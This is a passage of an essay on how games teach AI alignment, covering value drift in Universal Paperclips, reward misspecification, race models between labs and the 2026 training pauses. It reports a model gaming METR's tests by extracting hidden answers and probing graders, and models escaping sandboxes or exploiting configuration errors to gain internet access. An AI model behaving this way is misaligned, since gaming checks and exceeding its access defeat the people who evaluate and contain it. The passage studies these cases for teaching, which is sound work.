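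Fandom's guide recommends giving probes at least 10 points of trust at first, with 6 for protection from hazards and 4 for self-replication. With fewer, dust and radiation can destroy them faster than they reproduce, and the player has to keep launching new ones by hand. But every extra point brings up the warning "Risk of value drift increased". Value drift is a gradual change in what an agent, or its copies, pursues. In the game, some probes stop working for the player and become "drifters", which attack the rest.

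A player who cares only about having more loyal probes may accept a lot of drift. Suppose 1,000 probes with low trust grow by 10% a minute through copying, while 1% a minute drift away. With more trust, the rates are 20% and 2%. These rates are invented, and the example leaves out hazards and fighting. After an hour, the results are as follows.

| | Loyal probes | Drifters |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 176,000 | 19,000 |
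| High trust | 20.6 million | 2.3 million |

High trust produces over a hundred times as many loyal probes as lower trust, and over a hundred times as many drifters, which become enemies. The ratio is about one drifter for every nine loyal probes in both cases, so a player who watches only that ratio will see no reason for caution. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces a third-stage screen in which the player has lost 5.9 octillion of 77.6 octillion descendants to drift, or about one in thirteen.

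The player now has the problem that the supervisors had in the first stage. Capable agents are useful because they work without constant direction, but this also lets them do more damage if their goals change. The clip-making AI has the same reason to make its copies share its goal as Bostrom's machine has to protect its own. Players who dismissed the supervisors' concerns may take value drift seriously because they lose probes to it.

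The player's oversight is no better than the supervisors' was. The player can't examine a probe for signs of drift or persuade a drifter to come back, and instead adjusts the design, reads the tallies of losses, and fights. The rules give no cause for the drift, which removes a share of the fleet much as radiation does. The player learns that delegation carries a risk, but gets no practice in telling a reliable agent from an unreliable one. The player's one advantage over the supervisors is a warning about drift that appears every time trust goes up.

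### The drifters' war

Combat becomes available once there are a million drifters. The player can then assign some of the probes' points to fighting, and according to Fandom's guide, 6 to 8 are enough to win nearly every battle. Those points can't go into exploring or copying. Poor control of the probes therefore puts the player at a lasting disadvantage, whereas the supervisors' failure in the first stage did the player no harm.

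After ten million deaths in combat, the player can also raise the maximum trust for probes by spending 225,000 creativity to name each battle. The extra points make the fleet stronger but increase the drift that supplies the enemy. Later projects commemorate the dead, including a "Monument to the Driftwar Fallen", which takes 50 nonillion clips and earns 50,000 points of honour, and a "Threnody for the Heroes". These are odd purchases for a machine that supposedly cares only about paperclips, and they make the drifters seem less like a technical fault and more like the other side in a civil war.

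### Two endings

When the probes have explored the whole universe and no matter is left, the player receives a message from the Emperor of Drift. The drifters were once the player's own probes, and the Emperor says that everything they are was already in the player. He calls the player "obedient and powerful" and his own people quarrelsome and weak, and admits that they have lost. But he says that with no matter left, the player no longer has a purpose. He offers the player exile in a new world, where the player can continue to have a purpose, if the player leaves the remains of this universe to the drifters.

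The AI is "obedient" in that it has never stopped carrying out its original order, even though it hypnotised its supervisors, took their planet and has received no orders since the first stage. Escaping the supervisors' control did not make the player any freer to want something other than clips.

Accepting the offer works as a prestige. The player starts again, choosing either another universe with 10% more demand for paperclips or a simulated one where creativity grows 10% faster. The player has supervisors again and has to win their trust from the beginning.

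The other choice, "Reject", has the description "Eliminate value drift permanently". The player then dismantles the probes and the rest of the machinery to make the last few clips, and past a certain point can't restart the game. Drift ends and the player has complete control because there are no probes or other machinery left to control.

Lantz's instruction to make paperclips leaves open whether clips in other universes count, and the ending a clip-maximiser should choose depends on the answer. If only clips in this universe count, it should refuse the offer of a new universe, because it can then make a few more clips by dismantling itself. If clips anywhere count, it should accept, since a second universe could supply another 30 septendecillion.

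## Can an idle game teach reward misspecification?

Reward misspecification is hard to see in *Universal Paperclips* because the player has a clip count but nothing to compare it with. A player who turns the universe into clips has played perfectly and never sees the gap between the count and what the AI's makers wanted.

The first stage does slightly reflect what people want, through public demand for clips. But once the player has hypnotised the buyers, strong sales no longer show that anyone has a use for clips. A thoughtful player might recognise sales as a business measure that no longer reflects what customers want. The rules don't penalise this, though, so the player has to bring that judgement from outside the game.

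A designer could change the rules to make the gap visible. But people draw two lessons from the paperclip story, and only one is about a badly chosen reward.

### Two readings of the paperclip story

Many people retell Bostrom's story as one about a machine that takes an order too literally. A factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible but forgets to add "within reason", and the machine does exactly as told. On this reading, a more careful order would have prevented the disaster.

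The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, contains another reading. The entry, GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credits the idea to Yudkowsky and reports what he has since said he meant by it. In his version, people gave the AI some goal other than making paperclips, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The entry's newer title refers to tiny molecular squiggles, which are harder to imagine anyone asking for. The entry gives Yudkowsky's intention only at second hand, and the more familiar reading also has some basis, since Bostrom's 2003 essay mentions programmers who make a mistake in designing the goal.

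Researchers call the first kind of failure, in which people specify the wrong goal or reward, outer misalignment. In inner misalignment, the reward may be right, but the trained system pursues something else. For example, a delivery robot might train in a building where every correct door happens to be green. It earns points only for correct deliveries, which is what its owners want, and it gets full marks. If it has learned to look for green doors, nobody will find out until it works in a building with doors of other colours.

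Reward misspecification is a form of outer misalignment. A player who learns only about bad orders may conclude that better wording solves the alignment problem, but better wording would not help the robot, whose reward was already right. *Universal Paperclips* does not show which failure produced its AI, because the player starts with the goal and never sees where it came from.

The wiki entry also has a story that illustrates misspecification better. An AI told to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for human happiness, could reshape every human face into a smile. Readers can see at once that the count leaves out happiness, because they know why someone would count smiles.

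### A score that parts from the value

A small example shows how a game's rules could include the missing half. An AI runs a phone company's helpdesk and divides ten units of effort between solving customers' problems (honest work, *a*) and closing their requests without solving anything (gaming, *b*). The company counts closed requests, and gaming closes them faster, so the score is 2*a* + 3*b*. The true value is 2*a* − *b*, because customers who have to start again are worse off than before.

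| Honest work | Gaming | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | −10 |

Each unit moved from honest work to gaming the score adds 1 to the score and subtracts 3 from the value. A player who sees only the score will put everything into gaming it, and playing more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

With both numbers on the screen from the start, the player would see the problem immediately and have little to discover. Idle games offer a better method, since they unlock new options over time. In a longer version, the AI gets 2 units of effort in the first round and 2 more in each round after that. Gaming becomes available only in round 6. A player who maximises the score gets these results:

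| Round | Effort | Use of effort | Score | Value | Total value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Honest work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | Honest work | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 6 | 12 | Gaming | 36 | −12 | 48 |
| 9 | 18 | Gaming | 54 | −18 | 0 |

For five rounds the score and the value are identical, so the player has good reason to trust the score. In round 6 the score rises by 16, after rising by 4 a round. This feels like the breakthrough that idle players look forward to, but the value collapses in the same round. By the end of round 9, the player has a total score of 240 and a total value of zero. Honest work throughout would have produced 180 of each.

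The designer still has to decide when to show the value. Keeping it secret until the end will shock the player, and some players will object that they only followed the game's instructions. That excuse could also apply to a trained system, so the objection is a good way to start a discussion. But players may blame the designer for tricking them and think no further.

Delayed harm might seem fairer. If customers cancel their contracts four rounds after the AI ignores them, neglect in round 6 causes losses in round 10. By then the player has come to depend on gaming the reward, but still has time to work out what caused the losses and change course.

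Both designs work best the first time, because a player who already knows about the true value will maximise that instead. Showing a true value also suggests that the company could have used it all along. A real phone company has only customer surveys, cancellations and complaints, which are also proxies.

### Watching an agent chase points

Another way to reveal the gap is to let the player watch someone else maximise the score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example. Researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. The researchers assumed that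 the score would reflect finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than human players'.

Viewers can see both the burning boat and the score, so they need no explanation of what went wrong. For this reason the example has lasted in teaching, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) still uses it in a textbook exercise on value alignment.

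DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best, unless they take a mathematical form called "potential-based". In a simplified version of that form, a boat might gain 5 points for each stretch it moved forward and lose 5 for each stretch it moved back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

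OpenAI also suggested having the agent imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course, or having people judge some of its attempts. Another option was to train it on many racing games, so that it learned finishing is usually the point. OpenAI warned that this might fail too, since an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as minor even when the stakes were higher. It proposed these remedies in the post without testing them on the boat.

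An idle game could let the player set the AI's reward, as researchers do. In the helpdesk example, the player would choose *w*, the number of points the AI earns for each unit of gaming, and then watch what it does. The score becomes 2*a* + *wb*. If *w* is 1.9, the AI does only honest work. If *w* is 2.1, it does only gaming, and the value falls from 20 to −10. The player learns that a small change in a reward can completely change the behaviour. They may also notice that 1.9 is a very inaccurate score for something harmful, yet it causes no trouble as long as honest work earns more points.

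The same reward can then fail if a new rule limits customers' problems to six units of honest work, which leaves the AI with four spare units. With *w* at 1.9, the AI uses them for gaming because that still earns points. The score is 19.6 and the value is 8, whereas leaving those units idle would have produced a value of 12. To prevent this, the player has to make gaming lose points.

This is a simple case of a problem that *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) studies mathematically. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists when an agent chooses from a finite set of policies. The helpdesk reward is unhackable while the AI must spend all ten units and has enough honest work to do, but it becomes hackable when the work runs out. Whether a reward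 is safe therefore depends on what the agent can do, and idle games keep adding new actions.

Some games already have the player train an AI. In *How to Train Your Snake* (2017), a neural network controls each of four snakes. The player buys upgrades that help the networks learn, and wins when the snakes reach a certain length. *iNNk* (Villareale, Acosta-Ruiz et al., 2020) argues that configuring the networks may help players understand what such systems can do. To teach misspecification, a game would also need to let the player specify the reward and get it wrong. For instance, a player who rewarded the snakes for every second they survived might find them circling in a corner, away from the food.

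### A hiring game with a fixed ending

*Survival of the Best Fit* (2019), a free browser game, puts the player in the human's role in a similar problem. Gabor Csapo, Jihyun Kim, Miha Klasinc and Alia ElKattan made it with $25,000 from the Mozilla Foundation. Their university, NYU Abu Dhabi, says in a profile of them, also titled *Survival of the Best Fit*, that educators around the world use the game.

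TechTalks' *This online game wants to teach the public about AI bias* (2019) describes a game in which the player runs a start-up and chooses engineers by reading their CVs. Investors demand faster hiring until the player can't keep up. The company then trains an algorithm on the player's decisions and data from a large technology company, and hiring becomes ten times as fast. Later, well-qualified applicants complain that the algorithm has rejected them, and reporters discover a bias against people from one city. The company faces a discrimination lawsuit, loses its investors and shuts down.

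The algorithm in the game learns to reproduce past decisions, so strictly speaking, nobody writes a reward. Those decisions are a proxy for the quality of the applicants. The game exposes the proxy through the harm it causes, which leads to complaints only after the player has enjoyed the gain in speed.

MSU CMSE's *Data Generation Sheet* shows how the proxy fails. Rachel Roca and Emily Bolger adapted the notebook for a Michigan State University course from the makers' code. The program generates 1,000 orange and 1,000 blue applicants and scores each from 0 to 9 on skill, work experience, schooling and ambition. Blue applicants tend to score lower, and they also need a higher total to count as employable. After rounding, the threshold is 16 for orange applicants and 23 for blue ones. In the notebook's sample run, 66.3% of orange applicants and 4.7% of blue ones qualify.

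The hiring algorithm learns from these results. Its data leaves out each applicant's colour but includes which of two cities they live in. About nine in ten orange applicants live in one city and nine in ten blue applicants in the other, so the algorithm can use city as a substitute for colour.

Players may come away with a different explanation. The Wilson Center, a research institute, includes the game in a list of teaching games and describes it as amplifying the player's own bias. In the blog post *Survival of the Best Fit*, van der Laken (2019) at first understood the game in much the same way. A reader then pointed out that players who hire only blue applicants still end up with an algorithm biased against blue applicants. Van der Laken tried this and got the same result. A commenter who claimed to have worked on the game admitted that it was "a bit hardcoded" to reach its message,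 and said that the bias came from the larger data set.

That is plausible as an account of machine learning. The notebook trains and tests its algorithm on 1,500 records, and a player who judged 30 applicants by hand would add only 2% more. But the game also presents the algorithm as copying players' decisions, so a player who favoured blue applicants learns something false about what caused the bias. In the story, the company's mistake is using another firm's data without checking it. A story about that mistake would still suit the project's aim, which the Survival of the Best Fit wiki describes as showing how developers' decisions affect algorithms' decisions.

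MSU CMSE's *Day 24 Pre-Class*, an assignment from the same Michigan State course, has students play the game, and one of its aims is for them to read the code behind a simulation. A teacher could also use the fixed ending by asking students to replay the game with different choices and note what stays the same. They would then be examining the game as they might an algorithm, by changing the inputs and checking the outputs.

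### Players take shortcuts too

A teacher can also find examples of reward hacking in how people play. Fandom's strategy guide for the first stage of *Universal Paperclips* begins by recommending an autoclicker, a program that clicks the mouse for the player. It makes at least 10 clicks a second, and up to 80 on some computers. According to the guide, the first 2,000 clips take about ten minutes at a relaxed pace, or one minute with an autoclicker.

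Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what Lantz intended. The autoclicker defeats his purpose if he wanted players to tire of clicking and welcome their first machine. But if he wanted to show how readily people hand their work to machines, players who automate the clicking have understood the game well. The clip counter goes up in both cases. Students who have used an autoclicker know that they meant no harm and only wanted to raise the number faster, which may help them see that a system can game its reward without malice.

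People also choose not to take some shortcuts. In *iNNk*, one player draws a secret word and teammates try to guess it before a neural network does. They could win easily by telling each other the word. Villareale and colleagues left them free to do so, assuming that people would rather have a good game than an easy win. They did limit the ink for drawing, because players in playtests most often misled the network by covering their drawings with extra lines and shapes.

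A score can therefore work well for people even when it has obvious loopholes, because most players want something besides points. The people who played *CoastRunners* may have preferred racing to circling in a lagoon, or they may never have discovered that circling scored higher. When a score brings money or status, people show less restraint. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cites universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

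### When a model games the test

Evaluators of AI systems also have to decide which ways of earning a score are legitimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

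GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
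|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

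The results show that a current model will game a test, but not why. Its training may have rewarded it for passing tests by any available means. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The harm can extend beyond test scores, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, which reduced the pressure on it to hide its intentions. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents that its own monitoring had caught. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

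METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The number of cheating attempts a company detects is itself a proxy for honesty, and it can fall because a model cheats less or hides its cheating better. The helpdesk game could include this problem with a complaints counter and two upgrades that each bring it to zero. One upgrade would solve the customers' problems, and a much cheaper one would remove the complaints form.

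## How do laboratory-management games set safety against speed?

Some management games focus on how haste tempts a company to hide complaints instead of dealing with them. The player runs a laboratory or a country that is building AI, and divides a limited budget between making the AI more capable and making it safe. Neglecting safety may cause a disaster, but spending too much on it may let a rival finish first.

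### Who pays for haste?

In January 2018, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released a modification (mod) of *Civilization V*. In the original strategy game, each player leads a civilisation from ancient times into the future and can win by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaces the spaceship with superintelligent AI. The researcher Shahar Avin managed the project, and Shai Shapira developed the mod.

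Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes a game in which players buy buildings that produce AI research points, and the first civilisation to collect enough wins. But every research centre on the map adds to a single counter of AI risk. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter, but the technology for them arrives long after players can build research centres. Players can also develop military AI, which gives them an advantage in war but adds considerably to the risk.

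Because all the civilisations share one counter, a single cautious player can do little to slow it. Suppose, for illustration, that each research centre adds 1 to the counter every turn and four civilisations have four centres each. The counter then reaches 800 in 50 turns. If one civilisation closes all its centres, it gives up its chance of winning through AI, and everyone gets only 17 more turns. If all four close half their centres, they get 50 more turns and nobody falls behind. Players can try to arrange this because the mod lets them negotiate AI treaties, according to Civic Tech Field Guide.

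Even the treaty only gives the civilisations more time. They would do half as much research per turn for twice as many turns, so they would have the same number of research points when the counter reached 800. They benefit only if they use the extra turns to develop and build safety centres.

In *AI Lab*, haste harms the player's own company. Its maker, mmilovanovic87, released a 30-to-45-minute demo of the first phase in April 2026. The player manages computing power, trains models and aims for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Revenue collapses if capability grows too quickly without alignment, and rivals overtake the player if it grows too slowly, although the maker plans to introduce rival laboratories properly only in the second phase.

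These two games differ in why a laboratory might spend money on safety. In *AI Lab*, neglecting alignment is bad for business, so the owner has a reason to invest in it even without a treaty or concern for others. In the *Civilization* mod, a player who builds an extra research centre gets all of the points but shares the risk with everyone else. Both situations occur in practice. A company will lose some customers if its chatbot gives them wrong answers, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. Someone who played only *AI Lab* might conclude that customers will always punish an unsafe laboratory before it does serious damage.

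Critics also objected to how certain the disaster is in the *Civilization* mod. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer complained that players know exactly when the AI will take over, whereas much of the real danger comes from not knowing. Mike Cook, who created a game-designing AI called Angelina, complained in a blog post that the mod taught players that any experiment with AI leads to destruction, because a rogue AI always arrives unless they prevent it. He worried that people would take this message more seriously because of Cambridge's name. His post is quoted in a MetaFilter thread, *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018).

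A hidden threshold, for example somewhere between 400 and 1,200, would answer the reviewer's objection but not Cook's, because the disaster would still come eventually. To answer Cook's, the designer would have to include some games in which the AI turned out to be safe without any special effort, and decide how often.

Avin told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to reach a wider audience and to test researchers' own understanding of the risk by building it into a simulated world. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives 'Superintelligence' Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* reports that one of the mod's new technologies is "Orthogonality Thesis", so players research Bostrom's claim like any other technology. The name doesn't explain the claim. The arguments are in the game's built-in encyclopedia, and the Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer discovered those entries only after finishing the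 game.

### Rivals, regulation and ways to win

*The Choice Before Us* (2025) is an incremental game by a developer who posts on LessWrong as Nick. The player builds a small AI research laboratory until a rival appears. Players who build too slowly lose resources to the rival, while those who build too fast without alignment cause a disaster in which everyone loses.

Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a proposed AI safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and have to shut down. The player is still under pressure, because the world has come to depend on the laboratory's medicines, materials and climate technology. Nick's route to victory is "Tool AI", which has a limited scope and helps people without replacing them.

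One player enjoyed realising that they had been unlocking "A", "G" and "I" separately and boosting each to level up. They had been building AGI one upgrade at a time without noticing, much as a first-time player of *Universal Paperclips* may release the HypnoDrones without knowing what they do.

In *The Choice Before Us*, the interface may start to misbehave as the player's AI becomes more powerful. Nick designed it this way to make misalignment feel real and a little unsettling. The player is a human who relies on the screen to run the laboratory and notice when something is wrong, and the screen becomes less reliable as the stakes rise. The controls in *Universal Paperclips* keep working however powerful the AI becomes, because the player is the AI. The misbehaving interface may still make misalignment look like an easier problem than it is, because it gives the player a visible warning.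 METR was concerned that future models might misbehave without any warning.

Nick made the game for the Keep The Future Human *Creative Contest*, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The contest offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital works that would spread the ideas of the essay *Keep The Future Human* and motivate people to act on them. In the essay, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody can win the race to AGI. The organisers listed a "tycoon-style video game" among the entries they hoped to receive, and asked for works that take no more than 20 minutes to enjoy. Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries, partly on how well they engaged with his ideas.

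Nick started from the essay's view when he wrote the rules, so the Tool AI victory reflects a conclusion the essay had already reached, and the game is partly advocacy. A player can discover how hard it is to build Tool AI while a rival races ahead, but can't use the game to test whether Aguirre is right about AGI.

*Project Basilisk* began with a more conventional goal, reaching AGI before anyone else. The player hires researchers, buys computing power and sells the laboratory's products to pay for both. The alignment chapter of 31 March 2026 added a second branch of research with 12 milestones (motion-cactus, 2026). The player has to balance four separate measures of alignment to keep the AI helpful, honest and harmless. The player also decides how much autonomy to give it, up to complete freedom, and has to respond to ethical dilemmas, alignment incidents and research moratoriums. The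 game has 15 endings, which depend on the player's management style and progress in alignment.

With four measures, a player can't treat safety as one bar to fill, as they can with Trust in *Universal Paperclips*. With so many endings, the kind of AI the laboratory builds also matters, as well as who builds it first. One player thought the new chapter was much easier than the original race because so many more research projects strengthened the laboratory. If so, the chapter may do less than the original game to make players feel that caution requires sacrifices.

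Players of the original race disagreed about whether caution could win. At one point they choose between deploying their AI early and waiting. One player had never won after waiting, and reported that the growth from early deployment far outweighed its drawbacks. Another had won after choosing verification, apparently the same cautious option, and believed it was only slower. The March update may have changed whether caution can win, because it also made competitors slower early in the game and faster later. Motion-cactus listed this under "Balance", along with other changes to the difficulty.

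### A race with numbers

A small model shows how much such adjustments matter. Suppose a laboratory spends a share *s* of its budget on safety and the rest on capability. It takes 10/(1 − *s*) turns to finish its AI, and the risk that the AI causes a disaster is 0.6(1 − 2*s*) for any *s* up to one half. The laboratory finishes in 10 turns with a 60% risk if it spends nothing on safety, and in 20 turns with no risk if it spends half its budget on safety.

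A player with no rival should choose *s* = 0.5 and wait the 20 turns. To beat a rival who will finish at turn 14, the player must keep *s* below about 0.29, which makes the risk about 26%. The figures for other rivals follow.

| Rival finishes at | Safety share must stay below | Risk of disaster at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 12 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Turn 14 | 0.29 | 26% |
| Turn 16 | 0.38 | 15% |
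| Turn 18 | 0.44 | 7% |
| Turn 21 | 0.52, more than the player needs | None |

The technology is the same in every row, and so is what players must give up for safety. Players will learn that laboratories have to gamble if they face the rival at turn 14, but that caution has no downside if they face the one at turn 21. A designer who wants an exciting game has a reason to choose turn 14, whatever they believe about the real race.

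The designer also decides how much a rival's win is worth to the player. Suppose the player values their own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at *v*. Racing against the turn-14 rival is worth about 0.74, the chance of avoiding disaster. If the rival's AI is certain to be safe, the player should let the rival win whenever *v* is above 0.74. If the rival's AI is as risky as the player's own, letting the rival win is worth only 0.74*v*, so the player should race whenever *v* is below 1.

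Many games count a rival's victory as a defeat, so *v* is zero. The player should then race even if the risk of disaster is 99%, because a 1% chance of winning is better than none. This follows correctly from the scoring, but a real laboratory would be wrong to do the same, because its staff would have to live with the result and could die from it.

Players who go bankrupt start again with bonuses, which further reduces the penalty for recklessness. In a comment on the game's page on another site (monocular, *Project Basilisk*), one player said they enjoyed the game more after learning that "bankruptcy is a feature not a failure". Another player, who didn't know about the bonuses, had been restarting too early to receive them.

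Suppose a player in the model has no rival but can start again after a disaster. If the player spends half the budget on safety, success takes 20 turns. If the player spends a third, each attempt ends in 15 turns with a one in five chance of disaster, so success takes 18.75 turns on average. The quickest strategy now carries a 20% risk of disaster on each attempt, even though nobody is racing the player. Restarts are a fair way to represent bankruptcy, since people who lose one company can found another, but a poor way to represent a disaster that would leave nobody to try again.

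### When rivals respond

The rival in this example finishes on a fixed date whatever the player does. Real competitors watch one another, and human players, such as those in the facilitated role-playing game Intelligence Rising, can also bargain or bluff. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which every team chooses its own level of safety.

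Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI either succeeds, with probability *s*, or causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

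Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the first case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* increases its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than watching another team win, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose *s* = 1.

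With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. A higher *µ* also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

With two teams, *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, the risk rises as the teams learn more about capabilities. It is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both. A leader who sees a rival close behind knows that cutting corners would be worthwhile, which teams can't tell if they don't know where they stand. A game that displays the rival's progress puts the player in a position similar to that of the fully informed teams.

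When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) has a safety level of only 0.3. With half the enmity, the same lead would give 0.6. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer had a similar experience in the *Civilization* mod. Playing at an easy difficulty and far ahead of the other civilisations, the reviewer saw no need for military AI and waited until safety centres were available.

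On this account, a laboratory can slow down only as far as its lead allows, unless its rivals slow down too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and making agreements that move the teams away from the equilibrium. A rival on a fixed schedule can't respond to any of these, so a game with such a rival will make cooperation look pointless unless the designer adds something like Nick's safety framework.

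### The pauses of 2026

In the simplest of these races, any lab that slows down loses. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, which gives a rough test of that rule.

OpenAI was the first to pause training. In August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This second pause ended on 1 October and lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

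On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

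These decisions contradict the strictest version of the rule, in which no laboratory in a race can risk stopping at all. Both companies accepted a delay while competing with each other, and OpenAI resumed training within two weeks of its September pause. The incidents also gave OpenAI a reason to stop long before anyone had won or lost. The race models include no such reason, because nothing goes wrong in them until the end. *AI Lab* is closer to what happened, since its player suffers for neglecting alignment during the game.

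The pauses are a weak test of the milder claim that a laboratory loses its lead by slowing down, because they were short and there is no agreed point at which to judge who won. Anthropic's pause was also only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down as much as it thought it could under that pressure, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

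The turn-14 race can illustrate the possible benefit of a six-week delay. If each turn represents four weeks, the delay lasts one and a half turns. A laboratory that spends 20% of its budget on safety finishes after 12.5 turns with a 36% risk. If it uses the delay to raise that share to almost 29%, it finishes just ahead of the rival and reduces the risk to about 26%. If it instead stops work for six weeks and then continues as before, it finishes just as late, but the risk stays at 36%.

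Both companies used the time to work on safety. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also dealt with over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. None of these figures measures how much the risk fell. In the model, the player can look up the effect of each extra unit of safety spending, but no laboratory has such a formula.

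The companies also responded to each other. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This proposal falls short of a pause and commits OpenAI to very little, but a game rival that finishes at turn 14 whatever the player does could not make even that offer.

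Amodei still sees AI development as a race. He calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants legislation to bind every American developer, much as the safety framework in *The Choice Before Us* binds the player's rival.

He has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The equivalent in the model is a player who spends half the budget on safety whatever the rival does. Against a rival due to finish at turn 14, that player finishes six turns too late, unless the rival has to meet the same standard.

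## When is oversight worth its cost, and can a game show it?

The laboratory games let players buy safety, but usually as a single quantity that lowers a risk. In practice, some safety spending pays for people who check what a machine is about to do and stop it when necessary. Whether they are worth paying for depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much work has to wait for their checks.

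### Why a machine might accept a veto

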